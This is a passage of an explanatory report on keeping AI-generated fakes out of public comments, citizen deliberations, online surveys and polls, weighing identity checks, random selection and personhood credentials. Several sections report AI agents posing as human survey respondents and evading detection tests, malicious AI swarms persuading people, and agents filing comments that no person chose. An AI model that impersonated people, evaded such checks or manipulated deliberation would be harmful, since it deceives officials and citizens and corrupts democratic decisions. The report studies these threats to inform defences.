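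The bill cautiously leaves each agency to decide how to treat computer-generated comments. It states that it doesn't change how agencies consider mass comments, which it describes as a vital part of rulemaking. It also gives GAO, Congress's audit office, two years to recommend ways of identifying computer-generated comments. That is sensible, but agencies would have to write their own policies a year before the recommendations were due.

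More advice may come from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS). The agency studies federal procedure and recommends improvements, including ways to make public participation in rulemaking more effective (ACUS, 2024). In April 2026 it advertised for consultants to study how agencies process comments, aiming to issue formal recommendations, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026). In October it asked the public for comments on the same subject.

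### The dispute over verification

Agencies could prevent many fakes by making everyone prove who they are before commenting. Bot Mutiny quotes Azzurra Moores of Demos, a British think tank, who warns that anything that blocks bots also hinders real people. Kelly Hickler, a planner who helped write a guide to hybrid commenting, told Planning Magazine that online participation lets officials hear from people with caring duties, shift work or disabilities. These people are also the least likely to have time for a complicated identity check. Hickler adds that fear of a data leak can keep people from commenting.

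Nader Afzalan, who studies technology and community feedback at the University of California, Berkeley, wants officials to check which community a commenter represents, as well as whether the commenter is a person. He suggests asking for a ZIP code or for the commenter's stake in the matter, such as whether they cycle regularly when the subject is bike lanes. Hickler also favors ZIP codes because they reveal little about the commenter. These questions help officials sort the replies but offer poor protection against impersonation, because anyone who has bought a list of names and addresses already has the ZIP codes, and an AI agent can falsely claim to cycle regularly.

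Plummer argues that fake comments make officials trust all comments less, and that new safeguards discourage real people from commenting. The Southern California district is considering human verification for all submissions and a secure comment portal. A portal would at least let the district see how each comment arrived, which is difficult when a platform emails comments on other people's behalf.

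Some commenters also need anonymity. An employee who knows that a factory is hiding its emissions can give a regulator valuable information but has good reason not to be named in a public file. Afzalan suggests validating people first and then granting them anonymity. This would protect them from employers and neighbors but not from the agency, and a person without legal status who comments on an immigration rule may fear the government most.

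An agency can avoid much of this conflict by checking the identity only of people who want to be counted as supporters or opponents, for example with a code mailed to their home. Anyone could still submit an argument without proving who they are, and officials would judge it on its merits. The anonymous employee could then still report the emissions, and 10,000 invented residents would add nothing to the total.

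### Arguments or totals

Most of the reward for faking comments would disappear if officials ignored how many comments each side received. Regulators who must justify their decisions with evidence can come close to doing this. For them, the main danger is that a flood of comments hides the few that contain something new. In a March commentary, the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2024) raised this concern about both mass campaigns and computer-generated comments, but noted that technology also makes it easier for people to follow proposed rules and respond.

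Elected politicians find it harder to disregard the number of comments they receive, and arguably they shouldn't. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator whose bill SB 1159 would let agencies ignore AI-generated feedback, told Planning Magazine that public engagement used to require some effort, which showed officials that people cared. Twenty thousand letters were evidence of public concern when each took half an hour to write. If software reduces the effort to almost nothing, a politician can infer much less from the same number of letters, even when every sender is real.

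A board that wants to know how many residents support a rule should commission a survey. A random sample of 1,000 people can estimate that share to within about three percentage points if most of those selected take part. Even a large number of comments can't do this, because people choose whether to send them. If 95 percent of the emails are against a rule that most survey respondents support, the emails may still come from real people with strong feelings, but the board will know that they don't represent residents as a whole.

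An agency that judges arguments on their merits is still vulnerable to AI. An AI agent can produce thousands of different objections, some citing studies that don't exist, and each takes an official longer to check than it took to write. Agencies can ask for a link to or a copy of any evidence that a comment relies on, and group similar objections before checking them. They should also look for the strongest version of each argument, which may come from someone who wrote only once.

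Knowing who paid for a campaign would help too. The UK required respondents to its vaping consultation to disclose any links to the tobacco industry, because an international treaty obliges the country to protect health policy from the industry's interests. The government summarized the views of the 307 respondents who disclosed links but didn't consider them in setting policy. The rule relies on honesty, and the government didn't ask directly about links to the vaping industry. Maani and Gilmore recommend explicit questions about conflicts of interest in future consultations.

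In Southern California, the board could have asked any firm that submitted comments in bulk to name its client. Even if a contact audit had found that all 20,000 senders were genuine, the board still wouldn't have known who had paid to find them.

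## Keeping online deliberation to real citizens

Participants in a deliberation talk to one another, not only to officials as in a consultation, so a fake participant can change real citizens' minds as well as add a false vote. The convener has to decide who may join and where they will meet.

| Format | Who can join | What a fake needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens drawn by lot, in person | People who get an invitation | A stolen invitation and someone to attend | Few seats, and members have to travel |
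| Citizens drawn by lot, on video | People who get an invitation | A stolen invitation and a convincing face and voice | Few seats, and members need a good connection |
| Open platform, checked against the resident register | Registered residents | A resident's personal details, or a code from their mailbox | Some residents give up or aren't on the register |
| Open platform, unchecked | Anyone | An account | Nobody knows how many people took part |

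Including more people also tends to make the discussion shallower, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out. It considers software that summarizes thousands of contributions a partial solution, but a summary of fake contributions is no more reliable than the contributions themselves.

### Open platforms

Polis is an open-source tool on which people write short statements and vote on one another's. It then sorts participants into groups that vote alike. Suppose 1,000 people vote on a statement and 550 support it. If someone adds 100 accounts that oppose it, support falls to 550 out of 1,100, or 50 percent, and the majority is gone. In general:

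added opponents needed = 2 × supporters − participants

If 510 of 1,000 participants supported a statement, just 20 fake participants voting against it would erase its majority. Attracting ten times as many real participants offers limited protection, because a statement with 5,500 supporters out of 10,000 would lose its majority to 1,000 fakes, which software could easily generate.

Measuring support within each group, instead of in total, gives some protection against fake accounts. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Nepal elects its first female prime minister on Discord* describes bridging, which gives more prominence to statements that win support from groups that otherwise disagree. A hundred fake accounts that oppose everything might then form a group of their own. But bridging makes small groups a better target. Suppose participants fall into groups of 800 and 200, and 120 people in the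 smaller group support a statement. Forty fake accounts that oppose the statement but otherwise vote like that group would cut its support there from 60 to 50 percent.

Decidim, a platform that many city governments use, lets organizers set stricter rules for voting than for debate. According to Decidim's *Information pages*, people who aren't registered residents can join debates and submit proposals, but in some processes only registered residents can vote on them. As in consultations, it makes sense to check voters more strictly than people who offer arguments. But organizers have to set up the check themselves, and Decidim warns that a default installation has no verified participants.

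Decidim's *Verifications* lists several checks, including a text message to a phone, a scan of an identity document, a code sent by post, a visit to an office and a comparison with the municipal register. A text message proves only that someone has a phone number, and AI can fake a scan. In the Catalan town of Sant Feliu, users enter their identity number and date of birth, according to Participa311 Sant Feliu's *How to authorize the Decidim user with the population register*. As with online petitions, this keeps out invented people, but an impostor can still enter a real citizen's details, so a posted code or an office visit is safer.

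Privacy law need not prevent such checks. The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT (2016), advised that a town council may use certain register data to confirm that participants meet the requirements. Administrators also have to repeat the check periodically because people move away and documents expire, so Decidim lets them revoke all verifications at once.

### Seats drawn by lot

An organizer can instead draw names from a register and invite those people by post. Suppose a city of 200,000 adults mails 5,000 invitations, 250 people accept, and a second draw picks 100 of them for the panel. If 55 members of an entirely real panel would support a proposal, about nine fake members who oppose it could reduce that support to 50, because each takes a real person's seat.

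Nine fakes are far fewer than the 100 in the Polis example, but placing each one is much harder. Only one resident in 40 gets an invitation, and nobody knows beforehand who it will be. Since not everyone who accepts gets a seat, an operator would need to steal about 25 invitations to get nine seats, which would mean searching the mail of roughly 1,000 residents.

Survey research supports the same approach. *Public opinion trends in American society* describes the threat from AI as substantially greater when AI can sign itself up for a survey than when researchers choose the participants first. The problem almost disappears in face-to-face interviews.

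Meeting in person has the same advantage for a panel, because a paid impostor has to sit in the room for days under someone else's name. Video saves travel and may suit people with small children. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) describes a video platform built for the small-group discussions in Deliberative Polling, a method that surveys people before and after they deliberate. But deepfakes make a face on a screen weak proof of identity. An organizer who wants to use video can check each member's documents once in person, for instance at a local library, and hand over the login there.

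The main drawback of a panel is that it leaves out 199,900 of the city's 200,000 adults. An organizer can give those residents a say by collecting arguments on an open platform for the panel to weigh. Fake participants can then submit arguments, which the panel can examine, but they cannot vote.

### AI respondents in surveys

Organizations that commission surveys must also choose whether to invite people or let them sign up. Many online surveys rely on people who sign up for a small payment. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent to test how well such surveys can keep machines out.

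One part of the program reads the questions on the screen and enters answers generated by OpenAI's o4-mini, an AI model. For each survey, the program makes up a person with an age, education, income, party and home state. It stores its earlier answers so that later ones fit them, and imitates human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. The instructions are about 500 words long and don't include directions for answering any particular question.

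Westwood gave the agent 20 standard attention checks 300 times each, and it made ten errors in 6,000 attempts. Some researchers try to expose machines with tasks that few people can do, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. The agent declined such tasks 97.7 percent of the time.

When told to favor one party, the agents still reported their assigned party affiliation, but at least 97 percent chose the favored party's candidate for president in 2028. Westwood calculated that adding 10 to 52 such respondents would have changed the apparent leader in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls averaged 1,599 respondents. Nobody inserted fake respondents into a real poll, and a real attacker would also have to get accounts accepted and selected for the survey. Westwood thinks polls that draw their samples from addresses or random phone numbers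 are probably immune.

Westwood's experiment shows what an agent can do but not how many agents are taking surveys. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for agents on seven platforms. They first tried 12 tests on 211 people in person and on several AI agents, and kept the five that best told the two apart. Only 2.4 percent of the people failed any of the five. On the platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one ranged from 6 percent at Prolific, which doesn't differ clearly from the human rate, to 41 percent at Amazon's MTurk. Some of those who failed may have been people who looked up or pasted in their answers.

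Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the threat and conflates several risks. One of these researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but Zhang and colleagues' low figure for Prolific gives the argument some independent support.

Zhang and colleagues also asked experts to build agents that would evade the tests. The tests caught all six agents whose designers hadn't seen the survey. They never caught a seventh, whose designer knew every test, but that agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, against 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a $1 payment. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody could make money this way. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) likewise describes users of survey agents as participants trying to earn a few dollars.

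At $6.23 each, the 52 fake respondents in Westwood's hardest case would cost $324, which is little to someone who wants to sway a poll. High running costs therefore protect a survey about shampoo much better than one about a close election. Researchers can make evasion harder by changing their tests often and keeping them secret, but drawing the sample themselves gives better protection.

### Nepal's Discord polls

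In September 2025, an online discussion that did not verify its participants' identities helped choose Nepal's head of government. The government had blocked 26 social media and messaging apps, and police killed 19 people at the protests that followed. Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned on September 9. Protesters had been organizing on Discord, a chat service which was not blocked, and now used it to discuss who should replace him.

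The discussion took place on a server run by Hami Nepal, a volunteer group that began with earthquake relief. Chowdhury (2025), in *Leaderless and Logged In*, quotes a participant who recalled that anyone who raised a hand got a chance to speak while polls ran. A journalist who watched one of these polls for *Generation Discord*, in Nieman Reports, saw cartoon avatars and usernames such as "Ghost", with Nepalis joining from around the world. Volunteers set up a fact-checking room, but nobody checked whether participants were Nepali, old enough to vote or using only one account.

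Gyawali (2026), in *Nepal's Gen Z Used TikTok and Discord to Win a Historic Election*, reports that 7,586 of the Discord server's 154,300 members voted in the poll on the next prime minister. Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, won with 50 percent. According to Chowdhury, just over 35,000 people were participating at the time of the decision, so turnout was between 5 and 22 percent, depending on which total is used. About 3,800 fake accounts would have been enough to bring any other candidate level with Karki. News reports don't suggest that this happened, but the poll was anonymous, so auditors could not contact voters to check.

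The poll had no legal force. According to International IDEA's *Nepal appoints first female prime minister following violent unrest* (2025), President Ram Chandra Poudel appointed Karki on September 12 under exceptional powers, although the constitution bars former Supreme Court judges from public office. The poll's political influence is harder to judge. The army had asked the protesters for a representative, and the Columbia Journalism Review reports that the army was in touch with the server's organizers about finding new leaders.

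Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University told Chowdhury that a core group had more likely settled on a respected figure and used Discord to "stage a public spectacle of ratification". The Nation (2025) reports that rival factions also accused Hami Nepal's leader, Sudan Gurung, of controlling access to the talks with the army. But one participant told Chowdhury that Hami Nepal's members had favored a different candidate, Balendra Shah, who withdrew, so the organizers may have shaped the outcome without dictating it. The decision was temporary, because Nepal held a parliamentary election the following March.

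Protesters in a crisis can't build a resident register, and identifying themselves may put them in danger. In Hong Kong, they used polls on the messaging app Telegram to decide where to go next. *Collective Information Security in Large-Scale Urban Protests* (2021) reports that these polls often drew several thousand votes and that it was unclear who was voting. But the protesters' smaller groups admitted new members through contacts made at the protests. Vouching of this kind could let a movement keep names secret while requiring a separate meeting for each fake account. Without vouching, organizers should describe a poll's results as the opinion of the accounts that voted.

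### When a fake persuades others

If one fake member of a 100-person panel addresses the whole room and persuades one listener in ten, it controls about 11 votes instead of one. Several fakes that seem independent could do more, because people tend to trust a view that others appear to have reached separately.

In the *Science* policy paper *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn of this danger on a much larger scale. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep the same identities over time, vary their wording while pursuing a shared goal, adapt to people's reactions and need little supervision. They report no experiment of their own, but draw on earlier research to describe what has already happened and reason from it to what swarms could do.

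| Documented | Forecast |
|---|---|
| People ran Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout | One operator runs thousands of AI personas that adjust to replies |
| AI models have changed deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings | Swarms join opposing communities and make them appear to agree |
| Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States | Coordinated doubt leads citizens to accept postponed elections |

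Schroeder and colleagues call the harms in their forecast "conditional claims that may materialize". The laboratory results make it plausible that AI can persuade people, but the Russian case suggests that a large operation does not necessarily have a large effect. A deliberation may be more vulnerable than Twitter because its members have agreed to listen to one another.

Members and moderators can't rely on how a contribution sounds to tell whether a person wrote it. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, 948 Britons compared answers from a television debate with AI imitations of the same speakers and rated the imitations higher on all three qualities in the title.

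A good discussion doesn't show that its participants are real, either. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had groups of six AI agents debate Korean policy questions and had other AI models grade the debates. Groups in which no agent changed its mind scored at least as well on respect, reasoning and responsiveness as groups in which agents did. The agents' answers before the debates also differed from national surveys by an average of 31 percentage points, so an organizer who filled empty seats with simulated citizens would add opinions the public doesn't hold.

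The same study suggests that similar answers may help reveal fake participants. Two agents playing people of the same sex, age, education and region picked the same pair of options on a questionnaire 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for two real people. A platform can look for accounts this similar, but an operator can make its agents more varied, and Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to imitate the patterns of genuine movements.

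Other defenses, such as small groups, limit a fake's influence without identifying it. In a group of ten, the same fake would address nine people and persuade about one. The organizer should assign the groups at random so that accomplices can't arrange to sit together. If the organizer splits 100 members, five of them fakes, into ten groups of ten, the chance that three or more fakes land in the same group is about one in 15. Changing the groups each session keeps such a cluster from lasting.

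Moderators can give everyone equal time, ask for the source of a surprising claim and stop abuse before its targets leave. To do this, moderators need training and groups small enough to manage. Nieman Reports describes volunteer moderators in Nepal struggling to keep order among tens of thousands of people. Meeting in person helps too, because people can talk over lunch, and an impostor has to keep up a false life story without help from software.

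None of this stops a real member from repeating a campaign's words. LogiVote, one of the message-writing apps that Kunst and colleagues describe, has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. A check against the resident register would admit all of its users. On an open platform, a campaign can send as many of them as it can recruit, but it can't choose whom a lottery picks. The organizer can also keep members' names private until the panel has voted, so that campaigns don't know whom to approach. (A member whose AI agent openly speaks for them raises a different problem, since nobody is deceived about who is talking.)

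### Errors the lottery inherits

Random selection is the best defense deliberation can borrow from elections, because it gives organizers a closed list and makes the participants hard to predict. But it is only as reliable as the roll it draws from. Entries for people who have died or moved away usually do little harm, since nobody answers the invitation. A fake entry is much more dangerous if somebody collects its mail, because that person will always accept. Real people rarely do, so such entries will be overrepresented among the participants.

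In the city that mailed 5,000 invitations, 5 percent of recipients accepted. The table shows what would have happened if one operator had added fake people to the roll and accepted every invitation sent to them.

| Phantoms on the roll | Invitations to phantoms | Real people who accept | Phantoms' share of the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 250 | 2% |
| 1% | 50 | 248 | 17% |

The low response rate multiplies the padding by nearly 20. Raising the response rate would help, for example by paying members for their time and visiting people who don't answer their letters. The organizer should also check the identity of everyone who wins a seat. Inspecting 100 people's documents would take a few days, while checking all 200,000 entries on the roll could take years.

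An identity check can't add people who are missing from the roll. For example, a lottery based on Northern Ireland's first individual register could not have picked the one adult in seven who was missing from it. An organizer can also draw from a second source, such as health records, but must first remove duplicates so that people on both lists don't have twice the chance of an invitation.

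## Giving people a private proof that they are one real person

Most checks that keep fakes out of a petition or consultation also tell the organizer who took part. An employee reporting a factory's emissions, or a protester in a country where the police are shooting protesters, may prefer to stay silent rather than give their name. A personhood credential would let them prove that they are real and haven't already taken part, without saying who they are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to anonymous credentials, which cryptographers first proposed in the 1980s.

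### How the credential works

The holder's phone creates a long random number, called the secret. It then makes a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope by hiding the secret while stopping the holder from swapping it for another. The issuer checks that the holder is a real person who hasn't enrolled before, signs the commitment, and records that this person has enrolled. The signed commitment is the credential. The issuer never sees the secret, and the holder later uses the credential without showing it to anyone, so the issuer can't recognize it.

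When the holder joins a process, such as a consultation, the phone calculates a marker:

marker = hash(secret, name of the process)

A hash is a calculation that always gives the same result for the same inputs and is practically impossible to reverse. Someone who takes part twice in one process therefore produces the same marker both times, but their markers in different processes are unrelated. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the marker comes from a secret in an envelope the issuer signed and reveals nothing else. Without this proof, anyone could make up markers. The organizer checks the proof and then looks for the marker among those it has already received.

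*A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials* (Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat, 2025) describes two ways to calculate the marker, one of which is simple enough to try on a calculator with small numbers. The phone turns the name of the process into a number, raises it to the power of the secret, divides the result by a fixed prime and keeps the remainder. Suppose the prime is 23, Ana's secret is 6, the name of a park vote becomes 5 and the name of a library vote becomes 7. Five to the sixth power is 15,625, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23, so Ana's marker for the park vote is 8.

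| Entry | Secret | Marker in the park vote | Marker in the library vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Ben | 15 | 19 | 14 |
| Clara | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| Ben, again | 15 | 19 | Did not try |

The park vote receives four entries but only three different markers, so the organizer keeps one of the two entries marked 19 without learning that Ben sent them. Nothing in the two lists shows that 19 and 14 belong to the same person. A snoop could try all 22 possible secrets in this small example, so real systems use secrets far too long to guess that way.

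The protection depends partly on details that an organizer might overlook. The issuer must accept only one secret per person, even when someone replaces a phone, because a new secret would produce a new set of markers. The phone has to take the name of the process from the website's security certificate, or a dishonest site could ask for the marker that a visitor uses elsewhere. Organizers also have to agree on the name, because if a ministry ran one consultation on two websites under different names, everyone could answer twice.

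Anyone who obtains a leaked secret can recalculate every marker its holder ever used, so the holder loses privacy retroactively. Mayrhofer and colleagues warn that a future quantum computer could also expose people whose markers came from the method in the example, though safer versions exist that require more computation. An organizer should therefore erase the connection between markers and votes once the count is final.

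### The case for personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues require that each issuer give a person at most one credential and that nobody be able to trace how the holder uses it, even if the issuer and the websites pool their records. Their argument depends on their claim that AI in 2024 could not pass for a person offline or break modern cryptography. If enrollment includes a step in the physical world and cryptography protects every later use, an operator can't create thousands of credentials. Email addresses and phone numbers are much easier to get in bulk.

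The physical step will probably outlast the cryptography. Bormann and Lehmann (2026) note in *Enabling Anonymous Credentials for Digital Identity Wallets* that a powerful quantum computer could forge credentials under current designs, so issuers should expect to replace the cryptography one day.

Adler and colleagues suggest that governments promote personhood credentials in public comment processes. An agency like Southern California's air regulator could then check immediately whether 20,000 emails came from 20,000 people. But a credential doesn't show where its holder lives or confirm the name on a letter. A campaign worker with a valid credential could still sign one letter as somebody else.

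A town that only wants to count its own residents can get most of the credential's benefit from a mailed code. The credential would help more in an open call that draws people from many places, or when the same people take part so often that mailing new codes becomes expensive.

Some of the people behind the proposal have a stake in the subject. Adler worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company that led development of the World ID credential. Adler and colleagues disclose this connection, thank a Tools for Humanity employee for contributing ideas, and state that they endorse no particular system.

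### Four ways to check a person

| Method | Coverage | Cost | Privacy | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government documents | Most people, but about 850 million have none | Low, because the state has already done most of the work | The issuer sees a legal identity at enrollment | Forged, borrowed or second documents |
| Iris scan | Almost everyone who can reach a scanner | Special equipment and staff | Nobody can change their eyes after a leak | Tampered scanners, false matches |
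| Gathering in person | People who are free at the set time | Everyone's time, every round | No names or scans needed | Low attendance, dishonest organizers |
| Vouching by acquaintances | People with well-connected friends | Almost nothing | No documents, but a map of who knows whom | One person vouched for by several circles |

An issuer that relies on documents can use software to check the signed data on the chip in many passports, instead of trusting an uploaded picture. A forger can't imitate the signature of the government that issued the passport by editing an image. A borrowed passport still passes unless a clerk compares the photo with the applicant. A dual citizen may have two passports, so the issuer also needs a way to notice that both belong to the same person.

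The best-known private issuer, World, scans people's irises with a device called an orb, turns each scan into a code, and checks that nobody has already enrolled with that code. World announced six million signups in July 2024, far more than the other systems that Adler and colleagues list. Proof of Humanity, for example, had about 17,000 members in 2022. Several governments have restricted World's data collection, saying it broke local law, though some later lifted their restrictions. Outsiders also struggle to verify that a proprietary scanner has no hidden flaw. World has published the orb's design, but that doesn't prove every orb in use matches it.

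Iris scans can also produce many false matches in a large population, as comparisons of American voter rolls did, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. Suppose a scanner mistakes two strangers for the same person once in a billion comparisons. A town of 10,000 has about 50 million pairs of people, so an error is unlikely. A country of 50 million has 1.25 quadrillion pairs, which would produce about 1.25 million false matches. Each one could lead the issuer to refuse a real person as a repeat applicant, so a national system needs much greater accuracy and a way to appeal.

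Pseudonym parties, an idea developed by the computer scientist Bryan Ford, use no records. Everyone who wants a credential comes to one of several halls at the same hour. The doors close, and each person gets one token on the way out. Since nobody can be in two halls at once, this limits people to one token each without identifying them, much as indelible ink limits voters to one vote. Observers can count the people leaving and compare the total with the number of tokens, which makes it hard for organizers to slip extra tokens to their friends. But if 100,000 people each spend two hours on it, a single round takes 200,000 hours of their time, and people who work shifts or can't travel will miss out.

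Vouching is the cheapest method but the worst at ensuring that each person gets only one credential. BrightID, for example, analyzes an anonymous map of who is connected to whom. DiResta considers such systems the most protective of privacy but doubts that they work well at scale. She also warns that they can shut out newcomers, dissidents and isolated people. Vouching systems are good at showing that a person exists, but someone with separate friends at work and at church might get a credential from each group. Similarly, a poll worker who recognizes a neighbor can't know whether that neighbor has already voted in another ward.

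Some systems instead check that a credential comes from a genuine, approved device. That proves little about the number of people, since one person can buy a hundred phones.

Montenegro (2026) concludes in *Programmable Participatory Governance* that no existing method combines uniqueness, privacy, scale and resistance to Sybil attacks. For official decisions, checking documents in person seems the best starting point, because the state has already paid for most of the checking and the other methods mainly help people the state has missed.

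### Europe's identity wallets

The largest project that could supply such credentials is the European Union's digital identity wallet, a phone app that stores official documents. According to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a guide from Estonia's Information System Authority, every member state must offer one within two years of December 24, 2024, when the first detailed rules took effect. Using a wallet is voluntary and generally free.

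Most countries will miss the deadline. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* quotes the EU's cybersecurity agency as saying that nobody had deployed or certified a wallet in early 2026. By September, three countries had delivered one, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* (2026), a tracker last updated on October 26, also lists three wallets in production and eight more in public trials. But in Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), a Latvian official says practically no country will be on time. He may be counting only certified wallets, since the European Commission is still working on the certification requirements.

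Germany's wallet launches on January 2 with around 40 partners (Liang, 2026, *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’*). Estonia, which already lets citizens vote online with a state-issued key, did not invite bids to build its wallet until May 2026.

These wallets are not yet personhood credentials. An ordinary digital signature works as a unique serial number, so two websites that saw the same signed document could tell that they had the same visitor. To prevent this, issuers give each phone a batch of documents with different signatures, and the phone uses each one only once. But Bormann and Lehmann point out that a malicious issuer could still connect the uses, because it signed the whole batch. In a separate presentation, Lehmann concludes that the design doesn't meet the EU law's requirement that nobody be able to link a person's transactions. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems*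 (2026) reports that digital rights groups have also warned that the safeguards aren't ready and that the wallets could make people easier to track.

Zero-knowledge proofs would close this gap, and practical versions have existed for 25 years. According to Bormann and Lehmann, they have been held back because official wallets may use only cryptography from an approved list and the secure chips in phones support only an older type of signature. Workarounds that fit existing chips take roughly 0.4 seconds per use. European standards bodies are working on them, and the EU is considering two for a second version of the wallet.

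Even then, a wallet might not limit people to one entry. Mayrhofer and colleagues explain that the EU wants people to be able to have several pseudonyms on one service, for instance to separate family purchases from business orders. They add a counter to the calculation:

marker = hash(secret, name of the process, counter)

The organizer of a vote would have to accept only counter 1, although a shop could accept any counter. The proof can enforce this limit, but only if the organizer asks for it.

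Official petitions and consultations seem to have made little use of personhood credentials so far. Much of the early interest came from online cryptocurrency communities, which wanted to give each member one vote. British Columbia's government was already issuing a similar credential in 2024, according to Adler and colleagues. In Europe, public services that require electronic identification, possibly including some petition sites, must accept digital identity wallets from the end of 2026. Signers would then prove their identity to the site, as they already can with a national electronic identity, instead of taking part anonymously.

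### Padding the issuer's list

Whoever issues personhood credentials keeps a list of the people enrolled, which is a kind of voter roll, and can pad it with invented people. Privacy makes the padding harder to detect because nobody can look up or phone the person behind an entry. If a dishonest official signs credentials for a thousand people who don't exist, their entries look exactly like everyone else's.

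Auditors can still check enrollment, where people are recorded by name. In one design that Adler and colleagues describe, the issuer keeps a list with one code, called a public key, for each credential. A holder proves that their secret matches some key on the list without showing which. If the issuer publishes the list, outsiders can compare the number of keys with the number of people enrolled, as election officers compare ballots with names in the poll book. A careful cheat would invent a person for each extra key, so auditors also need to do a contact audit.

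Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers, partly so that no single one can dictate terms or shut someone out. A person can then get one credential from each issuer. They accept this drawback because a handful of accounts per person is still far fewer than the thousands an operator could run today.

That is a sensible compromise for social media, but not for a close vote. Suppose 5,100 people support a proposal, 4,900 oppose it, and the town accepts credentials from three issuers. If 101 opponents each vote with three credentials, the opposition gets 5,102 votes and wins. A town that wants to count each person once should offer several ways to prove identity but record every enrollment on one list, so that someone who enrolled with a passport can't enroll again by having a neighbor vouch for them.

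### Selling, lending and handing over

The secret ballot made buying votes less reliable in America, because a voter could take the money and still vote as he liked. Someone who buys a credential avoids that risk by casting the vote directly, and can also use the credential in every other process that accepts it until it expires.

Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a service lets one credential open many accounts. People would prove their personhood and then hand the account to an AI agent. Something similar already happens with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep software out, which human workers solve for bots for a fraction of a cent. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground market in registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022. That range is too wide to give a good idea of the market's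 size, but it does confirm that people will sell this kind of access.

A personhood credential would be harder to sell in bulk than a solved CAPTCHA, because each holder can supply only one marker per process, while one worker can solve thousands of CAPTCHAs. If 10,000 people each charged $20 to let a buyer answer a consultation for them, the buyer would pay $200,000. The same number of unchecked entries would cost $450 at 4.5 cents each.

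Phones can add another obstacle by keeping a key in a secure chip, so that nobody can copy it, and requiring the owner's fingerprint or face at each use. A seller then has to give up the phone or approve every request. For 10,000 false entries, the buyer would need 10,000 people, four times as many as Turner thought New York's two largest gangs could muster. Large frauds would again need many accomplices, which is what made them risky before, though a seller who has dealt only with an anonymous account online can't tell the police much.

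Officials can also make a purchased credential less dependable by letting people easily cancel a credential and get a new one, so buyers know that theirs may stop working. The replacement has to contain the same secret, or the seller could vote a second time under a new marker. With the same secret, the buyer and seller both produce marker 19. If the organizer counts only the latest entry, as Estonia does with online votes, the seller can quietly override the buyer's entry.

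Limits on use across several processes are harder to enforce, because the markers from different processes look unrelated, so nobody can tell when one credential has been used to answer 50 towns' consultations in one day. To get around this, each entry could carry a second marker, calculated from the secret, the month and the counter, here a hidden number from one to ten. A person's first ten entries that month would still look unrelated, but an eleventh would have to repeat one of the ten markers. The towns would need to share a list of these monthly markers and set the limit high enough for an unusually active citizen.

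Holders can also give their credential to an AI agent without selling it. The count stays correct because the agent can add only one entry, though whether the agent may speak for the holder is a separate question. Like Estonia's digital signature, the credential can't show that its holder knows about the entry.

### Renewal and people without documents

Making credentials expire limits the damage from theft and sale. It also helps when someone reports a loss and the issuer, unable to recognize its own credentials because of privacy protections, may not know which one to cancel. If all credentials expire after a few months, the person can wait for the next round. Repeated gatherings make expiry automatic, since each produces a new set of tokens.

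But some real people may fail to renew each time they are asked. When Northern Ireland made everyone register again each year, many voters dropped off the register. An issuer could let holders renew from their phones most of the time and ask them to appear in person only every few years. That would inconvenience fewer people, but it would let someone who buys a credential use it for longer.

Requiring an official identity document to enroll would exclude the 850 million people who don't have one. Many more have documents but can't easily use them online, and Adler and colleagues note that refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. A hostile government could also refuse credentials to its critics, much as American states once used registration to keep citizens from voting. That history is a good reason to offer another way to enroll before making the credential compulsory. Enrolled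 residents could vouch for people they know, as Swindon allowed voters to do, and auditors could look for anyone who vouches unusually often.

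## Deciding what an AI agent may do on a citizen's behalf

If a citizen gives an AI agent their personhood credential, the organizer still counts one entry for one person. But officials have to decide how much of their participation people may delegate to software. A person who can't type may need an agent to fill in every box, while another may never find out what their agent filed.

### Four situations

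Suppose a council asks residents whether to replace the parking on Mill Road with a bike lane. Rosa, who lives there, might ask an AI model to turn her notes into a letter and then send it herself. She might instead have an agent draft the letter and file it once she has read and approved it. Or she might have told the agent months ago to look after her interests with the council, and it could then find the consultation, decide that she would oppose the bike lane and file an objection. Finally, an agent might file an objection that nobody asked for, in Rosa's name or an invented one.

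| Situation | Eligible | Counted once | Knowingly and by choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa writes with AI and sends the letter | Yes | Yes, if she sends one | Yes |
| Agent files a letter that Rosa approved | Yes | Yes, if it files one | Yes |
| Agent decides and files under general permission | Yes | Yes, if it files one | Doubtful: she chose the agent but not the objection |
| Agent files with no person behind it | No | There is nobody to count | No |
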